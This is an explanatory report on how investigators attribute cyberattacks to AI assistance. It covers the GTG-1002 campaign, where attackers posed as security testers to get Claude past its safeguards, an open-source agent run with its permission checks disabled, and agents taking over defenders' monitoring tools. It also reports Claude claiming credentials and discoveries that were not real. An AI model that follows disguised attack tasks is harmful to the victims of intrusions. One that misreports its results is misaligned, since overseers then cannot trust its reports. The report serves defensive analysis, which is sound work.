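# How to Attribute a Security Incident to AI Assistance, and How Confidently

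## What it means to attribute an attack to AI

Attributing a cyberattack to AI means claiming that an AI system did a specified part of it. The system is nearly always a language model, which is trained to produce text and code, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. In computer security, "attribution" also has an older meaning, which is naming the person, group or state behind an attack. A headline like "State hackers used AI to rob a bank" contains both claims, and the evidence for one may have little to do with the evidence for the other.

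An attacker can ask a language model questions in a chat window and then do the work by hand, or connect the model to tools so that it issues commands, reads the results and chooses its next step. A model connected this way is called an agent, and software that connects agents to hacking tools and gives them tasks is called an attack framework. Conventional automation means scripts, scanners and worms that follow fixed rules and contain no language model. Hackers have used it for decades, so a fast attack with nobody at the keyboard may not involve a language model.

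*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, reports that until 2025 the documented misuse of language models mostly consisted of attackers using them to write better phishing emails, develop malware faster, translate text and research targets. Since then, the paper argues, the model's role has moved from assistant towards operator.

### The stages of an intrusion

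An intrusion is a chain of steps, and an AI system may do only one of them. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) takes it as an axiom that every malicious activity has at least two phases, which must succeed in order. It adds that there is no agreed list of phases that fits every attack. Five phases are enough for this report.

The attacker starts by looking for a flaw, which could be a programming error, a forgotten test server or a password that nobody changed. Conventional scanners check a network against a list of known problems. Agents are more flexible. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a research survey, describes agents that split the scouting of a target into subtasks and combine live outside data with stored knowledge. A model can also read a program's source code and look for errors that nobody has reported. Such a flaw is called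 a zero-day if attackers can use it before the software's maker has a fix.

The next stage is the exploit, the code or procedure that uses a flaw to gain access or control. An attacker who knows about a flaw may still have a lot of work to do to build a working exploit. *ExploitGym* (2026) measured how well agents do this work by giving them real flaws and asking for working attacks. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120, while the weakest pairings of model and agent software succeeded on fewer than 15 each. Agents sometimes reached the goal through a different flaw from the one they were given. Investigators therefore can't tell which flaw a model used just from a record of the attacker giving it a particular one.

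At entry, the attacker runs the exploit or logs in with a stolen password, and sets up a way to come back. Then the attacker moves between machines. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, divides that work into obtaining passwords and keys, gaining higher-level rights on a system, and reaching further systems. A script can do all of it if its author foresaw the network's internal layout, while an agent can read an unexpected error message and try something else. Finally, the attacker takes data, or in some cases wipes or encrypts it. A model can then read through thousands of stolen files and pick out the valuable ones.

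Some models can carry out every stage of an attack, at least in tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how both models broke into a simulated network without human help. The network had fairly strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards.

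Weaker versions of this ability exist outside the big companies' servers. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its files and run it without a provider seeing how they use it. The US standards agency NIST reports that on an easier simulated attack of 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished in one of ten attempts. Results like these refute the objection that no AI could have carried out such an attack, but they do not show that an AI carried out a particular one, because skilled people can do every step too.

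### The four claims

Someone who says that AI was behind a break-in may mean any of four things:

1. AI found the flaw.
2. AI wrote the tools, such as the exploit or the program that copies out the data.
3. AI carried out steps under human direction.
4. AI ran the intrusion without a human.

Each can be true while the other three are false. In an invented example, an attacker enters a freight company's network through a flaw in its file-transfer server, uses an administrator's password to reach the customer database, and copies 40,000 records. That theft could have any of the following four histories.

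| The only true claim | Finding the flaw | Writing the tools | Issuing the commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI found the flaw | A model found it while reading the server's source code | The attacker wrote them | The attacker typed them |
| AI wrote the tools | The attacker read about it in a public warning | A model wrote them | The attacker typed them |
| AI carried out steps under human direction | The attacker read about it in a public warning | The attacker downloaded old, hand-written ones | An agent issued them, and the attacker set each task and approved each move |
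| AI ran the intrusion without a human | The attacker read about it in a public warning | The attacker downloaded old, hand-written ones | An agent issued them all after the attacker typed in the company's name and went to bed |

In every row, the freight company loses the same records and "AI-powered attack" is a fair headline, but the rows call for different responses. If a model found the flaw, the server's maker has reason to worry about what else a model would find in the same code. If an agent worked through the night with an old flaw and old tools, the freight company's most urgent problem is that it had not installed an update.

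In real incidents, several of these claims apply at once. A model may find the flaw and write the exploit, and an agent may then run it while a person supervises. The only two claims that can't both be true of the same part of an intrusion are that a human directed the AI and that no human was involved, and the line between these two is the hardest to draw. Even in the last row, someone launched the agent. "Without a human" therefore has to refer to a period of time, here from the launch to the theft, and a careful analyst states when that period begins.

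*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the OpenClaw agent, makes finer distinctions by sorting each action into one of four classes: the user directly instructed it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent initiated it, or the evidence does not allow a decision. If an attacker told the agent to "get the customer data" and the agent chose to switch off the company's alarms along the way, the theft would belong to the first class and switching off the alarms to the second. An investigator who has the agent's session records can often trace a command back through the agent's reasoning to the user's request. Without those records, most actions will probably fall into the fourth class. Even complete records don't guarantee a single explanation of the agent's actions, because a language model can respond differently to the same input.

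### How investigators name people and states

Much of the literature on attribution in the older sense is about distinguishing between separate questions. In the 2016 essay *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin works through an invented attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The hostile traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who knows nothing about it. George broke into her machine from a keyboard in Greece. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The group's head is a close friend of a senior Russian intelligence officer, who complained over dinner about something going on at the San Francisco facility.

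Lin separates three answers to the question of who carried out an attack: a machine, the human intruder who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately responsible, which this report will call the sponsor. Each answer provides clues to the next but does not establish it. Logs and an internet provider's records lead to Karen's computer and perhaps onward to the one in Greece. They cannot show that George was using it, because somebody else may have stolen his login. Even if it was George, whether to blame him, the crime group, China, Russia or Greece is partly a legal and political question, which forensic work alone cannot settle.

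Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, instead divide attribution by purpose. At the tactical level, investigators work out how the intrusion worked; at the operational level, what kind of operation and attacker it reveals; and at the strategic level, who is responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the tactical level to the strategic. Investigators may be able to establish from the server's files how the attackers got in, but they usually have to start with a guess about what the attackers wanted and then test it.

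Lin's real example is the security company Mandiant's 2013 report on a spying group it called APT1. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", meaning a well-resourced, long-running group.) Mandiant traced machines through blocks of internet addresses in Shanghai and keyboards set to simplified Chinese. It profiled several individuals by their online personas, but was much less sure of their real names. It was highly confident that the sponsor was Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, because the unit's mission, resources and location matched the group's. It conceded that a secret, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers might instead have spent years doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

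The most widely used scheme for organising such evidence is the Diamond Model. Caltagirone and colleagues describe every step of an intrusion as an event in which an adversary uses a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. The capability is the tools and techniques, anything from guessing passwords by hand to custom malicious software. The infrastructure is whatever delivers the attack and carries its communications, such as servers, domain names or hijacked email accounts. Analysts give each of the four elements its own confidence value and look next for any that are missing, using the known elements to find them, which is called "pivoting". For example, a malicious program on the victim's computer might contact a server, and the other computers contacting that server might turn out to belong to other victims.

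The adversary corner is usually empty at first. Caltagirone and colleagues divide it into the operator, who does the hacking, and the customer, who stands to benefit. These may be the same person or two people who have never met.

According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI in cyber defence, a single well-supported attribution report takes weeks of an analyst's work because evidence comes from many places and the adversary may have tampered with it. Analysts therefore compare competing explanations rather than only collecting support for the one they favour. Havránek, Kálnai and Kubátová give an example in *Toward transparent and trustworthy attribution of cyberthreats* (2025). An investigator finds two malicious programs on one computer, each normally used by one of two rival groups. The first group may have planted the second's program as a decoy, the second may have planted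 the first's, or both may have broken in without knowing about each other. A perfect match between a program and its usual owner is consistent with all three explanations.

*Threat Attribution Framework* (Hilt, 2026) describes the routine that a commercial team at TrendAI uses to attribute attacks. Analysts grade the reliability of a source from A to F and the credibility of the information from 1 to 6. A lone internet address gets D4, which makes it nearly useless as evidence, because attackers rent and share addresses. A custom-built program for loading malware gets A2. The team then builds the strongest alternative explanation it can, and raises its confidence only if the evidence rules that explanation out. Until then, the activity has only a temporary label.

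### Planted evidence and Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018, malware that researchers called Olympic Destroyer hit the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. According to Talos, Cisco's threat research group, the attack reportedly knocked out the Games' website, so people could not print their tickets, and the Wi-Fi failed for reporters at the opening ceremony. Within a few days, teams around the world had found features in the malware that they associated with China, Russia and North Korea, according to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia.

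Talos examined the clues. The software looked for a file whose name resembled one from a bank theft by Lazarus, a North Korean group, and it wiped large files in the same unusual way as a Lazarus program, destroying only the first 4,096 bytes. It shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool used by APT3, a Chinese group, but that tool derived from Mimikatz, which anyone can download. One function for generating encryption keys had previously appeared only in the software of APT10, another Chinese group. The method of spreading resembled that of NotPetya, a destructive program from 2017. The software also loaded pieces of a well-known public exploit but never used them. Talos concluded that the evidence was contradictory and that malware alone was not enough to identify the attacker.

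One clue that looked decisive was the Rich header, a small hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools leave in the programs they build. It lists the components that went into the program. The header in Olympic Destroyer was a "100% match" to Lazarus software, SecurityWeek reported, and it appeared in no other file in the database of the security company Kaspersky. But when Kaspersky investigated on site in South Korea, the attackers' apparent motives and methods did not fit Lazarus, so it did not name North Korea and instead re-examined the header.

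Kaspersky published the proof of forgery on its research blog, Securelist. The header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolkit from the 1990s. But the program referred to a library that did not exist then, and it began with start-up code that only the 2010 version of the toolkit produces. The header could not belong to this program, and somebody had copied it from a Lazarus file. Kaspersky then found a second version of the software, with a build time soon after the attack, in which the header was genuine. The attackers had apparently been in a hurry and forgotten to fake it. In 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over the attack.

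The attackers put their effort into faking the most convincing clue, an artefact (anything an attack leaves behind that someone can examine) that looked rare and technical. Kaspersky discovered the deception by comparing the artefact with parts of the same file that the attackers hadn't changed, and it had a reason to do so only because it had evidence from outside the file.

### What carries over to AI and what does not

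Most of the method still applies when the question is whether AI carried out an attack. An investigator can go through an intrusion event by event and ask whether a model did each one. Comparing competing explanations is if anything more useful here, because there are always at least three: a person did the step, conventional automation did it, or a language model did it. Olympic Destroyer, for example, used conventional automation to steal passwords and spread from machine to machine with no human typing, years before anyone had an AI agent that could do so.

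Planted evidence is a problem here too, as it is in other kinds of attribution. A state group that wanted to pass for an amateur with a chatbot could add the chatty comments that models tend to produce to its hand-written code. An attacker who did use a model could delete such comments in seconds. It therefore makes sense to ask how hard each artefact would be to fake and whether evidence outside the attacker's control can confirm it.

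The Diamond Model needs some adapting for AI, because an AI's corner of the diamond depends on what it did in the attack. An AI model that wrote the exploit belongs to the capability corner. A hosted model that an agent calls throughout the intrusion looks more like infrastructure. The model provider, which runs the model and holds the records of its use, resembles the internet and email providers that Caltagirone and colleagues list as unwitting helpers of an attack. If an agent ran the whole intrusion, software has replaced the adversary's operator, and only the customer is still a person.

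The idea of a fingerprint does not carry over from attacker groups to AI models. Investigators can recognise a group because it reuses servers and custom tools and keeps going after the same kind of victim. Hilt's team relies on these signals, which last across campaigns. A language model has recognisable habits too, but thousands of unrelated customers use the same model, so two break-ins that show the same model's style may have nothing else in common.

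In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had one model, Claude Opus 4.6, impersonate five known hacking groups from Russia, China and North Korea, and ran it 20 times against AI defenders on two simulated networks. In every run the agent began by scanning the target, listing its network services and guessing passwords. In 8 of the 10 runs on the easier network, it took over the defenders' monitoring tool and used it to control their machines, a tactic that none of the five profiles suggested. Later in those runs, however, the personas began to differ, and 55% to 80% of the techniques the researchers observed appeared in the official profile of the group the agent was impersonating.

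The "collapse" of attribution by technique in the paper's subtitle is too strong. All five profiles called for the three opening moves that the agents shared, and the monitoring tool was an obvious target because it came with ready-made passwords. The agents also used no custom malware, encrypted control channels or methods for covering their tracks, and real investigators rely a good deal on such things. But the experiment does support two more modest conclusions. Similar technique is weak evidence that two attacks share an attacker when both may have used the same model, and a match to a known group's profile is weaker evidence when anyone can paste that profile into an agent's instructions.

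Identifying the model, then, does not identify the attacker, and identifying the attacker does not show what a model did. If investigators proved that Unit 61398 robbed the invented freight company, the unit may still have used a model to run the entire intrusion, to translate one email, or not at all. Investigators would have to show what the model did at each step, and the evidence for that is split between the victim and the provider. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026), the victim sees the agent's actions but not the account behind them, while the provider sees the account and every call to the model but not what the agent did with the answers. (The paper uses "agent attribution" for the search for the operator behind an agent, which is closer to the older sense of "attribution".) Even matching the two sets of evidence identifies only an account, which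 an attacker could have stolen as easily as somebody could have stolen George's login.

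## What model providers' records can show

A hosted language model runs on its provider's computers, so every use of it passes through the provider. The agent software runs on the attacker's own machine. When the attacker gives the agent an instruction, the software sends the provider that instruction, the conversation so far and a list of the available tools. The model replies with text or with a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command". The software carries out any tool call and sends the output back with its next request. This repeats until the model finishes or the attacker stops it.

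A provider that keeps this traffic has the attacker's prompts, the model's answers, every tool call and the time of each. It also has the internet address behind each request and whatever the customer gave to open the account, such as an email address and a payment card. These records are the most direct evidence that an attacker used a model, because investigators don't have to infer it from the style of a script or the speed of an intrusion. It would be hard to find an innocent explanation if, for example, the freight company's logs showed a strange database query at 02:14:07 and the provider's records showed a model writing the same query, with the same misspelt table name, a second earlier.

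But the provider sees only what reaches its servers. The result of a tool call is whatever the attacker's software sends back, and it may come from the victim's server or from a practice copy in the attacker's own lab. If the model then writes that the password worked, the provider has a record of that statement, but only evidence from the victim's machine can confirm it. The provider also can't see what the attacker typed by hand in another window or asked another company's model to do.

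### The GTG-1002 case

The best-known attribution from such records concerns a spying campaign in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group the company labelled GTG-1002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and attributed the campaign to the Chinese state.

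The attackers had built an attack framework around Claude Code. An operator entered a target. The framework then split the job into small tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude, which used ordinary open-source hacking tools. Most of the tasks looked harmless on their own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, testified about the case under oath in December 2025 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He said the attackers spread the work over many accounts and hid their location behind a network they controlled. Anthropic detected them within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, when an automated system flagged the activity and prompted a human investigation. Over the next ten days,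 it banned the accounts as it found them. Even a provider has to work out which accounts belong together before it can describe an attack.

Anthropic gives two examples with timings. In one, Claude scanned a target and found a flaw that let outsiders make a server send requests on their behalf. It wrote and tested an exploit, then reported back. After the operator approved, Claude broke in and began mapping the internal network. Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other example, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, created a hidden account for later use, downloaded the data and sorted it by intelligence value. That took Claude two to six hours, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

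In a shorter blog post with the same title, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. They approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data.

Claude also reported successes that had not happened. It claimed to have obtained credentials that turned out not to work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Investigators who relied on Claude's own summaries would have counted break-ins that never took place. Anthropic's report does not explain how the company confirmed the real break-ins.

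Anthropic's blog post of 13 November 2025 originally said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. A day later the company corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which is hundreds of times slower. The full report treats the tempo as proof that the model was working autonomously. Even at the corrected rate, a person could not have read and approved each request. But a single instruction to an agent can set off hundreds of requests, so the rate doesn't show how often a person stepped in between batches.

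### Eighty to ninety percent of what?

The most quoted figure from the case is Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic has described that work in several ways. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* pointed out that the figure refers to "tactical operations" in the full report but to the campaign in the blog post. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that it was a share of the campaign's tasks, and also that it was a share of the work that previously required humans. Anthropic says it based the estimate on the tempo, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but it has not shown the calculation.

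Claude probably issued more than 90% of the commands, because the operators mostly read reports and gave approvals. However, many of those commands started conventional tools, such as network scanners. A scanner contains no AI and can send thousands of probes after a single command from Claude, so the scanner did nearly all of the work if one counts probes instead of commands.

Measuring by hours gives a similar result at first. In both of Anthropic's examples, Claude accounts for between 86% and 99% of the working time, depending on which ends of the ranges are paired. But Claude presumably spent some of that time waiting for scans to finish, and neither example includes the time spent building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building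 it was the hardest part of the system and that people had done it. If two people spent a month on the framework, or about 320 hours, and Claude then worked for ten hours on each of 30 targets, with half an hour of supervision each time, Claude's share of the total hours would be 47%.

A third possibility is that the figure measures the labour Claude replaced. Graham estimated that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. Ten of eleven people is 91%, just above Anthropic's range, so this may be the most natural reading. It is also the hardest to check, because it compares the real campaign with a hypothetical one.

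Counting decisions changes the estimate of Claude's role the most. People chose the targets and made all of the four to six decisions that Anthropic considered critical. Claude made far more decisions, but smaller ones, such as which stolen password to try on which system. The decisions people made help determine whether the campaign could have continued without them, while Claude's help determine how many skilled hackers it required.

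Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the use of its own model, so these counts leave out any work done without Claude. Anthropic also found signs that GTG-1002 handed its access to other teams once the first intrusions had achieved their aims. The counts don't include what those teams did.

The case best supports the third of the four claims, that AI carried out steps under human direction. Anthropic also reports that Claude found weaknesses in the targets' systems and wrote exploits for them. The fourth claim, that AI ran the intrusion without a human, may be true of the hours between two approvals, but it is false of the campaign as a whole. Klein told CyberScoop that this was why Anthropic had not called it "fully automatic or fully agentic". The report gives a stronger impression of autonomy when it describes the attack as "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

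### The critics

Outside researchers soon objected that they could check almost none of this. Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, meaning the internet addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that defenders use to recognise an attacker. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that, with such indicators, an organisation that had seen the same tools or attacking computers could have inferred that it was a target too. The Stack added that Anthropic had not named any of the open-source tools. It contrasted the report with one from the security company Volexity, which had published technical indicators for a different group that it believed was using language models.

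Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others with whom it had agreements. Graham later said under oath that the recipients included other AI labs, and that Anthropic had notified the affected organisations. This reasonably addresses the worry that victims weren't told, but it gives outsiders nothing to verify. SC Media listed what the security community usually looks for after a claim of this size, including technical indicators, third-party validation and statements from government agencies. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, breaks the campaign down into more than two dozen techniques. Its descriptions closely follow Anthropic's report, so it shouldn't count as validation from a second source.

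Other critics doubted that the model had acted so autonomously. Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs and asked why the attackers got what they wanted from the model 90% of the time when other users got refusals and nonsense. But the 90% is the model's share of the work, not its success rate. Most of the attempted break-ins failed, and Claude invented some of its results. The attackers also disguised their tasks, which would explain why Claude refused so little. The UK AI Security Institute's results with GPT-6.2 Astra have since weakened general doubts about whether a model can carry out a whole intrusion, although that model is more than a year newer than the ones GTG-1002 used.

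According to CyberScoop, Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber defence agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but noted that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had really accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done. The full report adds to this uncertainty. It says Claude broke the attack into tasks, but also that the framework's "orchestration logic" tracked the attack's progress and moved it from one phase to the next. If that logic was fixed code, conventional automation did part of the coordination. Samples of the prompts and tool calls, which Anthropic has, would settle the question.

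Then there is the company's interest in the story. Yann LeCun, at the time Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt", as heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported. Anthropic did stand to gain. Its report advertises a model that can do the work of a team of experienced hackers and recommends that security teams use AI for defence, and Graham cited the campaign before Congress in arguing for limits on China's access to advanced chips. (LeCun had a stake as well, since Meta had released open-weight models of its own.)

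The company's interest is a good reason to discount the superlatives and the unexplained percentage. It is a weaker reason to doubt the embarrassing admissions, such as that the company's safeguards failed, that detection took up to two weeks and that Claude made things up. It would also be odd for the company to invent the whole campaign and then describe it to Congress under oath, when the supposed victims and several competitors could contradict it.

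One objection concerns only the attribution to China. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why a state-sponsored group would use an American model whose provider was monitoring its use, and suggested that the hackers wanted the US government to notice. Anthropic's evidence for China included the network that hid the attackers, their choice of targets, and working hours with breaks for lunch and Chinese holidays. An impostor could imitate those hours, but even if Anthropic named the wrong sponsor, its records of what Claude did would be just as reliable.

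### The September 2026 misuse report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It answers some of the criticism because Anthropic published indicators for many of the cases, including attackers' internet addresses, domain names and Telegram groups. Other organisations can search their logs for these.

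Sources outside the company also support some of the evidence. Anthropic describes a Russian spying group that used hotel Wi-Fi systems to send guests to malicious pages, and Microsoft had published its own report on the same method in July. In a propaganda case, a post on X by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa matched Claude's output word for word. The freight company's investigators would hope for a match like this, between the provider's records and a public text that anyone can look up.

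This time Anthropic described who did what instead of giving an overall percentage. In the Russian case, a person made each targeting decision, agents ran commands in the victims' networks, and scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens with no human involvement. In an extortion case linked to the ShinyHunters criminal group, one attacker copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all the work. Descriptions like these are easier to compare with the four claims than a single figure for a whole campaign would be. Anthropic also warns against equating autonomy with harm, because a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

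Anthropic is more careful in this report than in its predecessor about what the records cannot establish. It reported the extortionists' boast that they could control electric-car chargers in people's homes as their claim. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers used Claude to search for flaws in network equipment, and Anthropic described one month's findings as more than a dozen "possible" zero-days. It declined to vouch for the audience figures on an election manipulator's dashboard because the manipulator's own software had produced them. Anthropic also states that once an influence operation's content is live, it can no longer track the operation itself and depends on public reporting and data from other companies.

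Some of the earlier doubts remain. Anthropic still chooses which cases to publish, and says it picked the most notable ones rather than typical misuse. Readers cannot inspect the underlying sessions. The company was also planning to go public that autumn, as WDBO noted, and parts of the report suit that purpose. In the report, Anthropic says the only misuse involving its newest and strongest models was one case of illicit copying by a competitor, and it accuses seven Chinese AI labs of such copying.

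### Where the records run out

An attacker who runs an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 on their own hardware leaves no provider records. An attacker who uses stolen access does leave records, but under the victim's name. Software usually reaches a hosted model with an API key, a secret code that the provider uses to identify which customer to charge. According to Anthropic, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys, and switched between them so that the traffic blended in with that of their owners. One of the ShinyHunters attackers used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In such cases, the prompts and tool calls are still equally good evidence that a model did the work, but the account details lead to another victim, as the trail in Lin's example led to Karen's computer.

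A hacker's files can name the wrong model if a service passes requests to a different model from the one it advertises. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap "Claude" access and secretly passed its customers' requests to another model. A hacker who bought this access would have files full of references to Claude, but Anthropic would have no record of the requests. Anthropic also says that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot is a competitor, so this accusation needs the same caution as Anthropic's other claims about rivals. If it is right, a hacker could have used Claude without knowing it, and investigators who asked only Moonshot might never have found out.

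Attackers also divide work between providers. The activist's framework had agents check findings from different AI models, and in a fake dating-app fraud, Claude handled the conversations while other labs' models did the remaining jobs. If an attacker uses one company's model to find a flaw, another's to write the exploit and an open-weight model to run the intrusion, each provider has a fragment that may look like ordinary programming or security testing. Providers can combine the fragments only by sharing what they know, as OpenAI did when it alerted Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya.

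All of this weakens providers' denials as evidence, such as Google's statement that attackers had probably not used Gemini to find a particular zero-day. The strength of a denial depends largely on what the provider searched for. Anthropic used automated safeguards and its own investigations to find the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, so an account that escaped both would not be among them. Finding nothing in flagged accounts is therefore weak evidence that the attacker did not use the model. Searching all traffic from the night of the attack for the exact text of the exploit and finding nothing is much stronger evidence, provided the company still has the records and the attacker did not rewrite the code afterwards.

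A provider's denial covers only its own models, even if it is certain to be correct. Suppose investigators think there is a 60% chance that the freight company's attacker used a language model, split equally among three hosted models and an open-weight one. Each model then has a 15% chance of having been used. If one provider rules out its model with certainty, the probability that AI was involved falls only from 60% to 53%. If the provider finds nothing, but its search would have caught such use only half the time, the probability falls to 57%. If all three providers ruled out their models with certainty, the probability would still be 27%, all of it on the open-weight model, which has no provider to ask.

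## Prompts, tools and servers recovered from attackers

If an attacker runs an open-weight model, the only complete record of what the model did may be on the attacker's own machine. Investigators sometimes gain access to such machines when police seize them, hosting companies hand over rented servers, or attackers accidentally leave servers open to the internet. An attacker who works from inside a victim's network may also leave prompts and tools there.

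Finding an attack framework on a machine shows only that the attacker had it, not that they ran it or that it got into anything. Google found that a China-linked spying group had tried to design an agent for scouting targets, but CyberInsider reports that the group never got past trying to build it. The group's files would have been good evidence that it planned to attack with AI, but not that it had carried out the plan.

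### What each kind of artefact supports

The most informative find is a session log, which is the agent software's record of a run. It holds much the same information as a provider's records, but the attacker can edit or delete it.

Agent instructions are text files that the software gives the model at the start of a run. They describe the model's role, its rules and the steps to follow, so they show what the attacker wanted the agent to do. Model settings show which models the software could reach and whether it needed approval before running a command. An attacker who turned off the approval requirement was willing to let the agent work alone, but many honest programmers also turn it off to avoid repeated prompts.

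An access key is mostly useful as a lead, because the provider can look up the account and its traffic. A large bill for AI use is a similar lead. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that criminals ran AI systems on companies' hijacked cloud accounts, leaving some companies with over $100,000 in charges for a single day. Such a bill proves heavy use, but criminals also resell stolen access to AI services, so the use may be unrelated to a break-in.

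| Artefact | Which of the four claims it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and session logs | Any of them, depending on the content | Whether the commands reached a real victim |
| Agent instructions | AI carried out steps, with or without a human | Whether an agent ran and followed them |
| Model settings | Weakly, that AI carried out steps or ran the intrusion | Whether the attacker used the model at all |
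| Access keys | None without the provider's records | Who used the key, and for what |
| Attack framework | None without signs of use | Whether it ran, and whether it worked |
| Malware that contacts a model | AI carried out steps on the victim's device | Who or what wrote the malware |

A large number of recovered commands is poor evidence of AI assistance. The Hacker News' *GitHub Commit History Exposes 80,409 Espionage Commands From Chinese-Speaking Hackers* (2026) describes commands found in the change history of a code repository. They cover two years, which makes about 110 commands a day, and a few people could type that many.

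### The DeepSeek case

A case from July 2026 shows that an attacker can have tools without using them, or use them without succeeding. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who goes by knaithe and KnYuan. The hacker used Telegram to send tasks to Hermes Agent, an open-source agent program, which used the Chinese model DeepSeek to make decisions. In response to one message, the agent started a file server in the hacker's home directory instead of a separate folder, which exposed the whole workspace to the internet. Unit 42 could read the settings, access keys, exploit scripts, target lists, command history and session logs. "We could see them testing and trying various attacks," Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew.

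The best evidence is the log of one session on 7 May 2026. The agent started with a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It downloaded a public exploit, listed 84 Langflow servers and found one that looked vulnerable, but the attack failed because the server lacked a setting the exploit needed. The agent then abandoned Langflow as a poor target, compared ten families of products, searched for popular new exploits and chose n8n, a workflow program with 25,209 installations visible in China. It sampled about 100 of these, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The exploit needed a web form that opened without a login, but every form the agent found required one. The log ends after the agent scanned more than 50 further targets without finding an open form.

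Unit 42 recovered no input from the hacker after the initial task. The session therefore supports a version of the fourth claim, that AI ran an *attempted* intrusion without human input after the first prompt, at least until the log ends. It does not support the claims that AI found the flaw or wrote the tools, because the agent took both from public sources. The log is also strong evidence against conventional automation, because it contains the model's stated reason for dropping Langflow, and a fixed script would have needed that change of plan written in advance.

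The same hacker did break into systems through what Unit 42 calls manual operations. The hacker used a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a network device, to take data from three organisations, and also ran commands on 11 servers that hosted Marimo, a programming notebook. Across both methods, the hacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets. A headline that combined "autonomous AI hacker", "460 targets" and "data stolen from three organisations" would mislead readers about what the AI achieved, even though the numbers are correct.

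The "manual" attacks may still have involved AI. The hacker had also given Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, full access to the folders for developing exploits, and Unit 42 found it notable that these folders matched the successful campaigns. A setting limited the local storage of Codex's answers, and no chat logs survived, so Codex may have written the Python scanners used in the successful attacks, or it may have written nothing. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed belonged to the campaign. This doesn't show which requests Codex answered. Whether AI wrote the tools used in the successful break-ins is therefore still unknown, and OpenAI's records are the obvious place to look.

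Claude Code was also on the machine, with its permission checks off and 12 tools approved in advance. Its session history had ten entries, of which nine were checks of the model or the connection and one was a request to install software. Without that history, an investigator who found the settings file might have concluded that Claude carried out attacks. The hacker had also copied a public exploit for a Palo Alto Networks product, but it contained placeholder values and could not have worked, and Unit 42 found no sign that anyone had run it.

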